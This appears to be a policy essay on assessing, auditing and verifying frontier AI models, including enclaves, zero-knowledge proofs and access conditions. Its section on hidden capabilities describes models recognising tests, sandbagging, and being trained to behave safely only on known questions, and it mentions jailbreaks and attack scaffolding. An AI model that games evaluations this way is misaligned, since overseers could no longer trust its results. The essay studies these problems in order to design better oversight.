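| Test | A finding that fails | A finding that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Could it turn out wrong? | "The model may assist attackers" | "The model takes over this network in at least half its attempts" |
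| Compared with what? | "It gives accurate advice on pathogens" | "Beginners succeed 10 points more often with it than with the best free model" |
| Does the evidence match the claim? | A written exam, used to predict laboratory work | A laboratory trial, used for the same purpose |
| How sure is the assessor? | "Low risk" | "Between 1% and 4%, at 95% confidence" |
| Who disagreed? | One agreed text | The agreed text, plus the dissenters' names and reasons |
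| Does the assessor gain from one answer? | The developer picks and pays the tester | A body with no stake in the release does |
| When does it lapse? | No date | "On 1 March, or sooner if the safeguards change" |

### The seven tests applied to Kimi K3

The British and American testing institutes, AISI and CAISI, assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and their assessment is a good one to try this on.

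The question in the institutes' assessment of Kimi K3 is precise enough that another laboratory could run the same test on the same simulated network and get a different number. The baseline is also clear, since the institutes compared Kimi K3 with the best public closed models. But that comparison only shows what a closed model would add. To decide whether publishing Kimi K3's weights would spread any new capability, a government would need to compare it with the best model people could already download.

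The evidence supports a modest claim about weakly defended networks, but not one about a bank with a security team, because nobody was defending the simulated network.

Ten attempts per model also leave a lot of uncertainty. The better closed model succeeded 7 times and Kimi K3 once, a 60-point lead with a standard 95% interval of about 17 to 81 points. That model almost certainly adds something, but the interval includes the 20-point limit worked out earlier for a very secure applicant, so the test doesn't quite prove that the lead exceeds the limit. With 30 attempts each and the same success rates, the lower end would have been about 36 points. The extra 40 runs would have cost a few thousand dollars at AISI's estimate of $85 a run for an older closed model.

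Neither institute earns money from the developer, Moonshot AI, or from its rivals. CAISI's political independence is less certain, because it belongs to the department that controls American exports and promotes American technology. Having a British partner reduces this concern, but joint authors also have a reason to settle on wording that both can accept, so it is more important to record any disagreement separately. American officials learned this from the nuclear agreement with Russia, when hurried reviewers had no time to ask what the draft had missed.

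The word "preliminary" in the title indicates that the assessment will become outdated, but not when readers should stop relying on it.

### Why a model may be more dangerous than its test results

A model can often do more than an assessor sees it do. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability, and the result depends on the instructions, the computing budget and the scaffolding, which is the software around a model that lets it plan, run commands and try again. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that put custom scaffolding around a commercial model in late 2025 and automated most of an operation against about thirty targets. An assessor who tested the same model in a chat window would probably have missed this ability.

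*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from more than forty researchers, acknowledges that an audit of a few weeks can't detect abilities that only sophisticated elicitation reveals. An assessor can at least show how the score changed as the testing budget grew. If the score was still rising at the end, it is a lower bound on what the model can do.

Models can also recognise tests. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts from tests and from real use. Shown one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have improved since then, so the gap may have closed.

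A model that recognises a test might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might also refuse dangerous requests more reliably than it would for a real user. Either behaviour would make it look safer than it is. Someone with access to the weights can check for sandbagging by briefly training the model on correct answers. If a handful of examples produces a big jump in the score, the model probably had the ability already.

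The opposite error can occur if a developer has trained a model on the test questions. The model will look more capable than it is, and a gatekeeper may refuse access needlessly. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's questions. They also suggest planting distinctive "canary" text among the questions, so that auditors can later check whether a model has learned it.

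Even an honest score may be a poor measure of how well a model can do the real task. According to RUSI, developers concede that many of their tests use harmless tasks as proxies, and that the results are sensitive to scaffolding and random noise. Written tests exaggerated the danger in biology, but cyber tests without a human operator may understate the danger of cyberattacks.

Finally, the developer may change the product after the test, which Brundage and colleagues call "configuration drift". The developer can relax a filter, connect a new tool or send some users to a different model without changing the weights. Auditors can also examine a company's flagship product and miss a riskier version elsewhere, such as a custom copy running in a customer's data centre. In either case, the recipient may get access to a version that the auditors did not test.

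Brundage and colleagues want a finding to lapse after any material change, though nobody has yet agreed how big a change should count. An auditor could check that the deployed model is the one it tested by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' answers.

### What 300 failed attacks can prove

Suppose that testers attack a hosted model's safeguards 300 times and never get through. If the true failure rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

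*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

The testers can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but they can't rule out a rate of 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same limit. If 10,000 people later make one attempt each, a 1% failure rate would let about 100 of them through.

In the cyber example above, a closed model without safeguards added 60 points to an attacker's chance of success. The next table treats that figure as exact and shows how much uplift could remain after a run of tests in which the safeguards never failed.

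| Attempts, all blocked | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Highest remaining uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 16 points |
| 30 | 9.5% | 5.7 points |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.6 points |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.06 points |

A gatekeeper that can accept 2 points of uplift would need about 90 attempted attacks with none succeeding. Each attempt has to be a complete attack, and three hundred rewordings of one trick may provide little more evidence than one attempt.

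The 1% figure also applies only to attacks like those the testers tried. Real attackers study the safeguards, keep whatever works and may share it, after which the safeguards can fail against that method close to 100% of the time. By Anthropic's account, CAISI rated Fable 5's original safeguards as extraordinarily strong, yet within three days of the release Amazon's researchers found a way past them. To judge how safeguards will hold up against attackers who adapt, it is more useful to know how many hours skilled people spent looking for a bypass, what access they had and whether they found one.

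### How accurate governments have been about nuclear weapons

Testing can't show what a recipient intends, so a gatekeeper may depend on intelligence agencies to judge that. A well-known failure of such judgment is the US National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 on Iraq, which the agencies wrote in about three weeks. Most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and they had moderate confidence that it would probably have a weapon between 2007 and 2009. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for banned weapons after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 and found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it.

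The estimate would pass several of the seven tests. It gave dates, so it could be proved wrong, and it stated its confidence. It also recorded dissent. The State Department's intelligence bureau was not persuaded that Iraq was rebuilding the programme, and Energy Department experts doubted other agencies' view that some aluminium tubes were meant as parts for enrichment centrifuges.

The October 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq cited the country's attempts to buy aluminum tubes as evidence that it was rebuilding its nuclear program. The evidence didn't adequately support that claim, because the tubes also suited ordinary artillery rockets. A public paper issued the same month mentioned that some specialists disagreed about the tubes, but not that they included the government's own centrifuge experts. Readers of the public version therefore couldn't tell how much weight the dissent deserved.

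A presidential commission reported in 2005 that it had found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, though they had worked in a climate that discouraged doubt. They had underestimated Iraq's nuclear work before 1991. This time they tended to treat missing evidence as a sign of concealment, which made it almost impossible for Iraq to prove them wrong.

Agencies have also underestimated weapons programmes. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for one. *Misestimation* (Montgomery and Mount, 2014) examines American errors in both directions. But in 2007 US agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and the IAEA's 2015 findings broadly agreed.

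Forecasts on more routine subjects seem to be more accurate. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them very accurate and, if anything, too cautious. Many were easier than guessing the state of a secret weapons programme, so the result doesn't directly apply to proliferation assessments. But it shows that agencies can measure their own accuracy if analysts state probabilities as numbers.

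AI assessors could build a record much faster than nuclear analysts. If an assessor puts the chance of an open model matching a closed one within six months at 70%, anyone can check half a year later. After a few dozen such forecasts, readers would know whether events the assessor rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Nobody can check predictions about refused applicants this way. The Commerce Department has not published any forecasts from its evaluations of "diversion risks" in June, so outsiders can't score those.

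### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Six American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, the accord calls for internal controls on model risks, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor to check both, and a board committee to oversee the auditors' reports. It imposes no penalties, sets no technical standards and puts no federal agency in charge.

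The companies have since agreed to hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026, as CNA reports, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditor may therefore start work a month before the standards it is supposed to check are in place.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could choose a narrow review by the firm that designed its controls, another could choose a thorough one, and both would have kept their promise. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor adds that careful firms need rules to keep careless ones from undercutting them. Both writers work in the auditing business and would gain from such rules, but they are right that a developer that wants a favourable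 report has an incentive to hire a cheaper, less thorough firm.

Letting the companies write the standards together could also create antitrust problems. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns of this risk in their regular meetings and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow development. It reports that California passed laws in October to create a process for validating AI auditors.

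The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. It covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold the AI Diffusion Rule used. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

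The Illinois law bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may go easy on a client to keep future work or access, even when its current fee is fixed. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees can raise doubts about the firm's independence. AI auditors would find it hard to stay under that limit because there are so few big developers. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that don't make auditors depend on the companies they audit, but the Accord does nothing to bring that about.

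The Illinois auditor can see unredacted versions of the safety documents a developer publishes, and anything else reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer can require the auditor to read them on site and forbid copying or notes. The Illinois General Assembly requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Officials may therefore have to judge a company's safety from a report that the company has redacted.

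The audit mostly checks whether a company follows the safety framework it wrote, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered. A bad report doesn't stop a release, and an annual audit would miss many models if developers released one every few weeks.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form, unless the only other sources are general-purpose AI models. A developer therefore can't excuse its model by pointing to a rival model that gives the same answer. Like OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline, this rule keeps the standard from weakening as rival models improve.

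### How much the auditor gets to see

On 16 November, OpenAI signed its first agreements with outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, their access may include source code, training data, conversations with researchers, and checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different stages of training).

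Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes the limits on two assessors' access to OpenAI. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it selects the employees Apollo may interview. Transluce gets only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The publisher of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI, but the article's account of the terms comes largely from the assessors' own announcements.

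Apollo has kept some useful rights, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers would at least know there was a gap.

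The quality of an assessment depends as much on how much time the assessors have as on their access. When two METR employees and another researcher investigated OpenAI's role in the July attack on the software platform Hugging Face, they spent six days on site in total. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

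OpenAI's new assessments mainly test whether its models might work against the company. A gatekeeper won't learn from them whether a particular customer would misuse or leak a model, but a proliferation assessor would need much the same access and publication rights.

### Grading the assurance

Because audits differ so much, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state an AI Assurance Level (AAL) for each one, so readers can see how much the auditor checked and how much it took on trust.

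| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model, with safety classifiers on or off, and a few internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Also some of the model's internals, logs, past incidents and staff from several teams | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
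| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also the hardware and tamper-evident records, with surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to cheat |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought the top two levels were not yet feasible and might be ready in 2027 at the earliest, with heavy investment. Several of them work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would win business if companies adopted the scheme.

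Apollo's four months at OpenAI seem closest to AAL-2 in length and depth. But an auditor at that level assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it, and Apollo's assessment depends more on that assumption because OpenAI controlled interviews and documents.

The level required for an access decision should depend on whether the gatekeeper can undo a mistake. AAL-1 may be enough for hosted access by a small group of customers, since the provider can cut them off. Releasing weights is permanent and should require at least AAL-2. That would be expensive for a small open-source developer, so a government that required it might have to pay for it.

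### Government or private assessors

The strongest reason to use government assessors is that they can get information nobody else can. They can consult intelligence on a recipient, run classified cyber tests and, where the law allows, demand documents. They also don't depend on fees from developers.

But they do depend on politicians. The administration that restricted Anthropic's models in June also controlled the agency that tested them. Officials can also share a mistaken assumption without anyone ordering them to, as they did over Iraq. Developers may be less open with a government that can punish them. RUSI reports that they are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator.

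Private assessors can hire specialists more quickly, publish findings that embarrass a government and compete to develop better methods. They need better methods because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Their main weakness is that developers usually choose and pay them.

Officials may also distrust assessors' politics. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the Trump administration was suspicious of many evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has called outside assessments "pseudoscience". An assessor with strong views about AI isn't necessarily wrong, but it should disclose those views along with its finances.

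As a compromise, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and units of the non-profit MITRE, to assess models. Government agencies would make the final decision. The research centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't need developers' money. Developers would no longer pay their own examiners, but the centres could still face political pressure because they depend on the agencies that would use their findings.

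A better arrangement would charge developers a fee, which a separate public body would use to assign private auditors. The auditors could publish their findings on the model without the government's approval. Intelligence agencies would still have to assess the recipients, since private auditors can't see the classified evidence. A reviewer outside the deciding agency could score the intelligence agencies' forecasts for accuracy and publish the totals without revealing individual cases.

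## Letting outsiders verify an assessment

Even after a good audit, most people have to take the auditor's word for the result. Intelligence about a recipient is usually classified, developers guard their weights as trade secrets, and a test that asks for working cyberattacks could be dangerous to publish. Publishing test questions also makes it easier for them to leak into training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites researchers who found strong signs of such leaks in about half of the 31 models they examined. But an allied government, a legislature or a company that has been refused access still needs some reason to believe the result.

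They may need proof of four separate claims:

- The assessor tested the model it names.
- It ran the test it describes.
- The test produced the reported score.
- The model now in service is the one the assessor tested.

### People who can see the evidence

The oldest method is to let a few outsiders with security clearances read everything and publish a summary. The classified annexes in the nuclear procedure work similarly. Cleared reviewers can examine all four claims and judge things no machine can, such as whether an informant is believable. But the public learns only that the reviewers were satisfied, and the government under review usually decides who gets a clearance. A useful summary would at least list what the reviewers saw, what they asked for and didn't get, and whether any of them disagreed.

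In some British national security cases since 1997, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate reads the secret evidence and argues the side of the person who can't see it, but generally can't discuss it with them afterwards. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that terrorism suspects under control orders, which restricted their movements and contacts, must still be told enough about the allegations to answer them. A company refused access to a model could have an advocate on the same terms. If it knew that the objection concerned one shareholder, it could tell the advocate that the shareholder had sold their shares two years earlier.

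A second institute can also repeat the test. If the model has open weights, the institute can simply download it and run the test on its own computers, but for a closed model it needs the developer's cooperation. Repeating the test roughly doubles the cost of testing. If the two institutes get the same result, a mistake or an invented result is less likely. But if they use the same test, its faults affect both results. For example, an exact copy of AISI's Zero Energy range would have included the wrong router setting.

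Disagreement is harder to interpret because it can arise by chance. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of finishing a cyber range on each attempt, and two honest institutes make ten attempts each. Their success counts will differ by three or more about 22% of the time, so one could report eight successes and the other five. The institutes should therefore agree beforehand on how large a gap would count as a contradiction.

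Governments can also test together, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. If each can watch the run, neither has to trust the other's record. Joint testing gives much less assurance to governments that didn't take part. China, for example, has little reason to accept a British and American finding about a Chinese model. A wider group would be more credible, but its members would be reluctant to show one another classified tests.

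Britain and Norway worked on a similar problem with nuclear warheads. From 2007 they developed a detector to test whether a sealed container held weapons-grade plutonium. It would show only a red or green light, so Norway could check a warhead without learning its design. Because both countries helped build the device, neither had to trust equipment the other had made alone.

### Sealed tests

An assessor can easily prove that it fixed the test in advance by publishing a hash of the test file before testing. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters (64 with the common function SHA-256), and changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string. In practice, nobody can work back from the hash to the questions or find a second file with the same hash. If the assessor later shows the file to a court or a cleared reviewer, they can hash it and confirm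 that the questions haven't changed.

A developer could work out a short or predictable test by hashing every likely version until one matched. The assessor can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

Sealing a test doesn't prove that the assessor ran it or reported the score honestly. An assessor could also seal 20 tests and reveal only the one with the most convenient result, unless it must publicly register each test when sealing it. Developers can be selective too. Trask and colleagues mention one that tried 27 private versions on a public leaderboard and then published the top scorer.

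An assessor's test questions stop being secret the first time the assessor uses them on an ordinary hosted model, because they reach the developer's servers in readable form. The developer can promise not to keep them, but the assessor can't easily check that it hasn't. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who knew the questions could train its model to underperform on them, or to behave safely only on them.

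### Secure hardware that signs a record

The assessor doesn't want to give its questions to the developer, and the developer doesn't want to give the model's weights to the assessor. Each can instead send its material to a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it.

The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a statement called an attestation, which contains a hash of the software the enclave is running. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's published certificates. If the software is public, they can also build it and see whether the hash matches. To fake the record, the computer's operator would need the manufacturer's help or a flaw in the chip or software.

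Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a small prototype and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks on it. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, which they compressed to fit into the enclave's memory. The enclave ran on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip. At the prices the paper lists, the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the graphics chip's $0.12. The paper's own figure of 21.7 times is for ordinary processors without the enclave. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version, so a signed score for the compressed model can't be treated as the full version's score.

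Graphics chips with enclaves should remove most of that overhead. In a pilot published in November 2026, Trask and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, tested Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave with one Nvidia H100 chip. They used questions from a private safety benchmark that no model had processed before. AVERI, a non-profit auditing institute, controlled the questions and marked the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own secret questions. Trask and colleagues put the overhead at less than 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not their own measurements. A 2024 trial with the UK institute and Anthropic had used only GPT-2, an old model, and five rows of test data.

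Both sides may want to hide some of their code as well as their data, but hidden code could copy the other side's secrets out of the enclave. The proposed solution lets each side hide parts of its program, and the software confirms that those parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

The pilot didn't fully achieve this. Rewriting all of Google's proprietary code to fit the approved list would have been too much work, so AVERI agreed to run some code that it could not inspect. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud and supplied the service that verified the attestation. The pilot therefore protected well against an accidental leak of the questions, but much less against deliberate cheating by Google. AVERI's staff also marked the answers themselves, so anyone else still has to trust their marking.

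The largest models don't fit on one chip, so Trask and colleagues plan to link many enclaves together. But they say the main delay already comes from lawyers writing agreements and engineers reviewing code.

Attackers can also break secure hardware. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on enclaves. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, says that secure hardware offers limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. It concludes that trusted chips alone are unlikely to be enough when a hostile state controls the data centre. External sensors could help by recording power use, which roughly indicates what the computers are doing.

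Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each reader can rely on whichever they trust. This makes the result harder to fake but makes the model weights and test questions easier to steal. If two enclaves each have an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that an attacker controls both, and can fool a reader who requires both signatures, is 0.01%. But the chance that at least one leaks the weights or questions rises to about 2%.

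In June 2026, Anthropic and US officials disagreed about the Fable 5 jailbreak. An enclave large enough for the models involved could have run Amazon's prompts on Fable 5 and several rival models, then released only the number of flaws each model found. This would have tested Anthropic's claim that weaker models could find the same flaws, and Amazon could have kept its prompts secret.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

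A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a chip manufacturer. The developer publishes a hash-like commitment to its weights. When the model produces an answer, the developer's software turns the calculation into a huge set of equations and generates a proof that they all hold. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. Producing a valid proof for an answer that didn't come from the committed weights is practically impossible if the system is sound and its software has no serious bugs.

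Such proofs used to be far too slow for serious models. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) needed 46 minutes to prove one step of a tiny language model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an earlier system, took 388 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter model.

Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic built FlashProve with academic and industry collaborators (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents the other system, from the company MoonMath.ai.

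| System | Model size (parameters) | What one proof covers | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | One token | 2,781 seconds | 2.7 seconds |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | One run of the model | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | A text of 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on average | 17 seconds |

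The times are only roughly comparable because they come from different hardware and FlashProve's model uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. Proving still takes much more computing than running a model. FlashProve used about 72 times as much graphics-chip time in typical runs and 94 times at the heaviest load, while Sable took 41 to 50 times as long.

FlashProve's proofs have important gaps. According to Solberg, each proof checks only one token of the answer by default, though an optional setting checks every token against a looser standard. A truncated answer also passes the check, so a developer that wanted a safe score could cut each answer off before the harmful part. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) notes that FlashProve hides the model's weights but not its architecture. FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens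 is also far too short for a long attack on a simulated network.

Sable covers the whole reply and much longer texts, but it isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable suits open models. Anyone can already rerun an open model, but with Sable a checker doesn't need the weights or a graphics chip.

Both systems prove claims about a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, because ordinary versions round their calculations in ways that vary between computers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that, in FlashProve's tests, none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's preferred token at every position. A developer that tested the whole-number version but served the ordinary one would therefore have proved nothing about the model its customers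 use.

Using 72 times as much computation may be acceptable for a test of a few hundred questions, but it would be prohibitive for every reply to every customer. South and colleagues suggest reducing the computation by letting the developer answer immediately and requiring it to prove a reply only if someone challenges it. At FlashProve's typical rate, proving one randomly chosen reply in 1,000 would add about 7% to the computation.

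If the developer secretly used a different model for 1% of replies, 300 random challenges would have a 95% chance of catching it. At one challenge per 1,000 replies, that takes 300,000 replies. This works for a large service but poorly for a single customer. With 5,000 replies, a customer would get about five challenges and a 5% chance of detecting the substitution. The developer must also record its replies before it knows which ones will be challenged.

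Less demanding checks exist for narrower purposes. The research programme MATS lists a statistical method that can detect almost perfectly, from two tokens of output, whether a model has been compressed to 4 bits. The hosting company Tinfoil (2026) says it publishes a cryptographic commitment to each model's weights and lets customers check on every request that its enclave is using those weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proof of which model is running as achievable with current methods.

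### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose a government will let hospitals use a hosted model if it completes no more than 10 of 500 requests for working cyberattacks. A protocol based on the one by Schnabl and colleagues would run as follows:

1. The assessor writes the 500 requests and a program to mark the answers. It adds a random number and publishes a hash of the whole package, along with the limit of 10.
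2. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights.
3. A secure machine starts up with public software and creates a fresh encryption key. It issues an attestation covering the software and the key, and both sides check it.
4. The assessor encrypts its package with that key, and the developer does the same with the weights. Only the secure machine can open them.
5. The machine hashes both files and stops if either hash differs from the published one.
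6. The machine runs the test and counts six completed attacks. It signs a record containing both hashes and the score, sends it to a public log, and erases everything else.
7. A hospital checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published ones. It now has good evidence for the first three claims, without having seen a single question or any of the weights.
8. To use the model, the hospital connects to another secure machine. This machine loads the weights, confirms that their hash matches the logged record, and signs each reply together with that hash.

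The last step checks whether the hospital is using the tested model. The public log should also record the start of every run, or the assessor could repeat the test until it got a score it liked.

The procedure can work perfectly and still support a bad decision because, as South and colleagues concede, a verified evaluation is ["only as useful as the evaluation itself"](#). If all 500 requests are openly for an attack, a model like GLM-5.2, which refused mainly openly malicious requests, could get a genuine signature for a low score and still help any attacker who worded requests more carefully.

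The hash of the weights also doesn't cover the safeguards around them. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had identical weights, for example, a signed record of Fable 5's low score would also match Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. The developer could switch off a classifier after the test, and every check in the protocol would still succeed.

The developer should therefore include its classifiers, hidden instructions and settings in what it hashes. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove some of these details for commercial services, including hidden instructions and the model's numerical precision. Its main demonstration so far used a model with 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that without such proof, outsiders would find it very hard to notice undisclosed changes that a company makes while a model is answering.

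Hashing the safeguards is also a problem because a developer may repair them every day, and each repair changes the hash. The secure machine could rerun the 500 requests after every change, which would take fairly little compute and keep the requests secret. But the developer would see a new score each time and could gradually tune its safeguards to the test, so the assessor would have to replace the requests now and then. Some safeguards, such as staff who investigate suspicious accounts, aren't software and can't be hashed.

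Tests on simulated networks would need still more engineering, because the whole network would have to run inside the secure machine. Any connection to the outside could leak the weights or the test.

### Why intentions are harder to prove

A model's weights are a file that stays the same between the test and the check. A hash identifies the file exactly, and an assessor can run the model again. None of this is true of a recipient's intentions. An applicant may change their mind a year after approval, and an assessor cannot repeat the applicant's decisions to see what else they might have done.

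Cryptography can still establish some facts about recipients. A passport chip contains data signed by the issuing state, so a provider can confirm that the document is genuine. A university could sign a statement that someone works there, and a company registry could sign one naming a firm's owners. A government could also publish a hash of its vetting file on the day it decides. If the recipient later went to court, a judge could check the file against the hash to confirm that officials hadn't invented the reasons afterwards.

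But outsiders can't tell from a genuine signature whether its holder is trustworthy, or from a hash of the vetting file whether an informant in it was telling the truth.

Secure hardware can verify test scores that help an assessor estimate *p₁* in the risk formula, but *q*, the chance of misuse or leakage, remains a judgement. Suppose everyone accepts that a model adds 2 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success and that a successful attack would cause $500 million in damage. If one assessor puts *q* at 0.1% and another puts it at 10%, their estimates of the expected added damage will be $10,000 and $1 million. Further proof about the model can't settle that disagreement. To contest the higher estimate, a refused recipient would need a security-cleared advocate who could read the intelligence behind it.

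## Setting, monitoring and withdrawing the conditions

Nobody can prove in advance that a recipient will behave, so an approval usually comes with conditions. Someone has to check that the recipient meets them and decide what to do if it doesn't. US officials have done this with exported weapons and technology for decades, and auditors have repeatedly found that the officials check too little and follow up too slowly.

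### The usual conditions

| Condition | Sign of a breach | Response with hosted access | Response once the recipient has the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only named people use the model | Log-ins from unfamiliar devices or places | Close those accounts | Tell the recipient to remove them |
| They use it only for approved work | Requests that don't fit the project | Tighten the safeguards or suspend access | Usually none until some harm comes to light |
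| The recipient meets security standards | A failed inspection or a break-in | Suspend access until it fixes the problem | Demand repairs, though a thief may already have a copy |
| It passes nothing on | Unusual volumes of use, or a copy online | Close the account | Sue or prosecute |
| It keeps logs | Gaps in the record | Suspend access | Demand the missing records |
| It reports incidents | Someone else reports one first | Suspend access and inspect | Refuse it the next model |
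| Approval lapses after a major update or incident | Use continues without a new review | End access automatically | Refuse updates, though the old copy still works |

Conditions must be specific enough for both sides to tell when the recipient has broken one. "Report any unauthorised log-in within 24 hours" is better than "report incidents promptly" because the two sides could disagree about what counts as prompt. Anthropic's June promises, as reported, were closer to the vaguer wording.

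A reporting condition also depends on the recipient's honesty. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) examined the Pentagon's list of 158 possible breaches by foreign governments that had received American weapons. The recipients had reported 15, and officials learned of another 12 from the news or social media. An AI gatekeeper could encourage reporting by punishing concealment more than the incident. For example, a hospital might regain access after fixing the problem if it reports a stolen password within a day, but lose access permanently if it hides the theft.

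### What a gatekeeper can take back

A provider can end hosted access the same day, as Anthropic did in June. If it knows who is using the model, it can instead suspend one employee's access, reduce the number of requests allowed or remove a risky feature.

The speed of the switch matters less than how soon the provider notices a breach:

**expected damage before cut-off = damage per day × (days to notice + days to act)**

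Suppose a breach causes $10,000 of expected damage a day, and the provider takes 20 days to notice it and an hour to close the account. The expected damage is then about $200,000. Closing the account in a minute instead of an hour would save about $400, but noticing the breach in 10 days would save $100,000.

Even if the provider withdraws access instantly, the recipient keeps everything the model has already produced, including any working attack code. The provider therefore has to find out what the model produced for that account and warn the people this output could harm.

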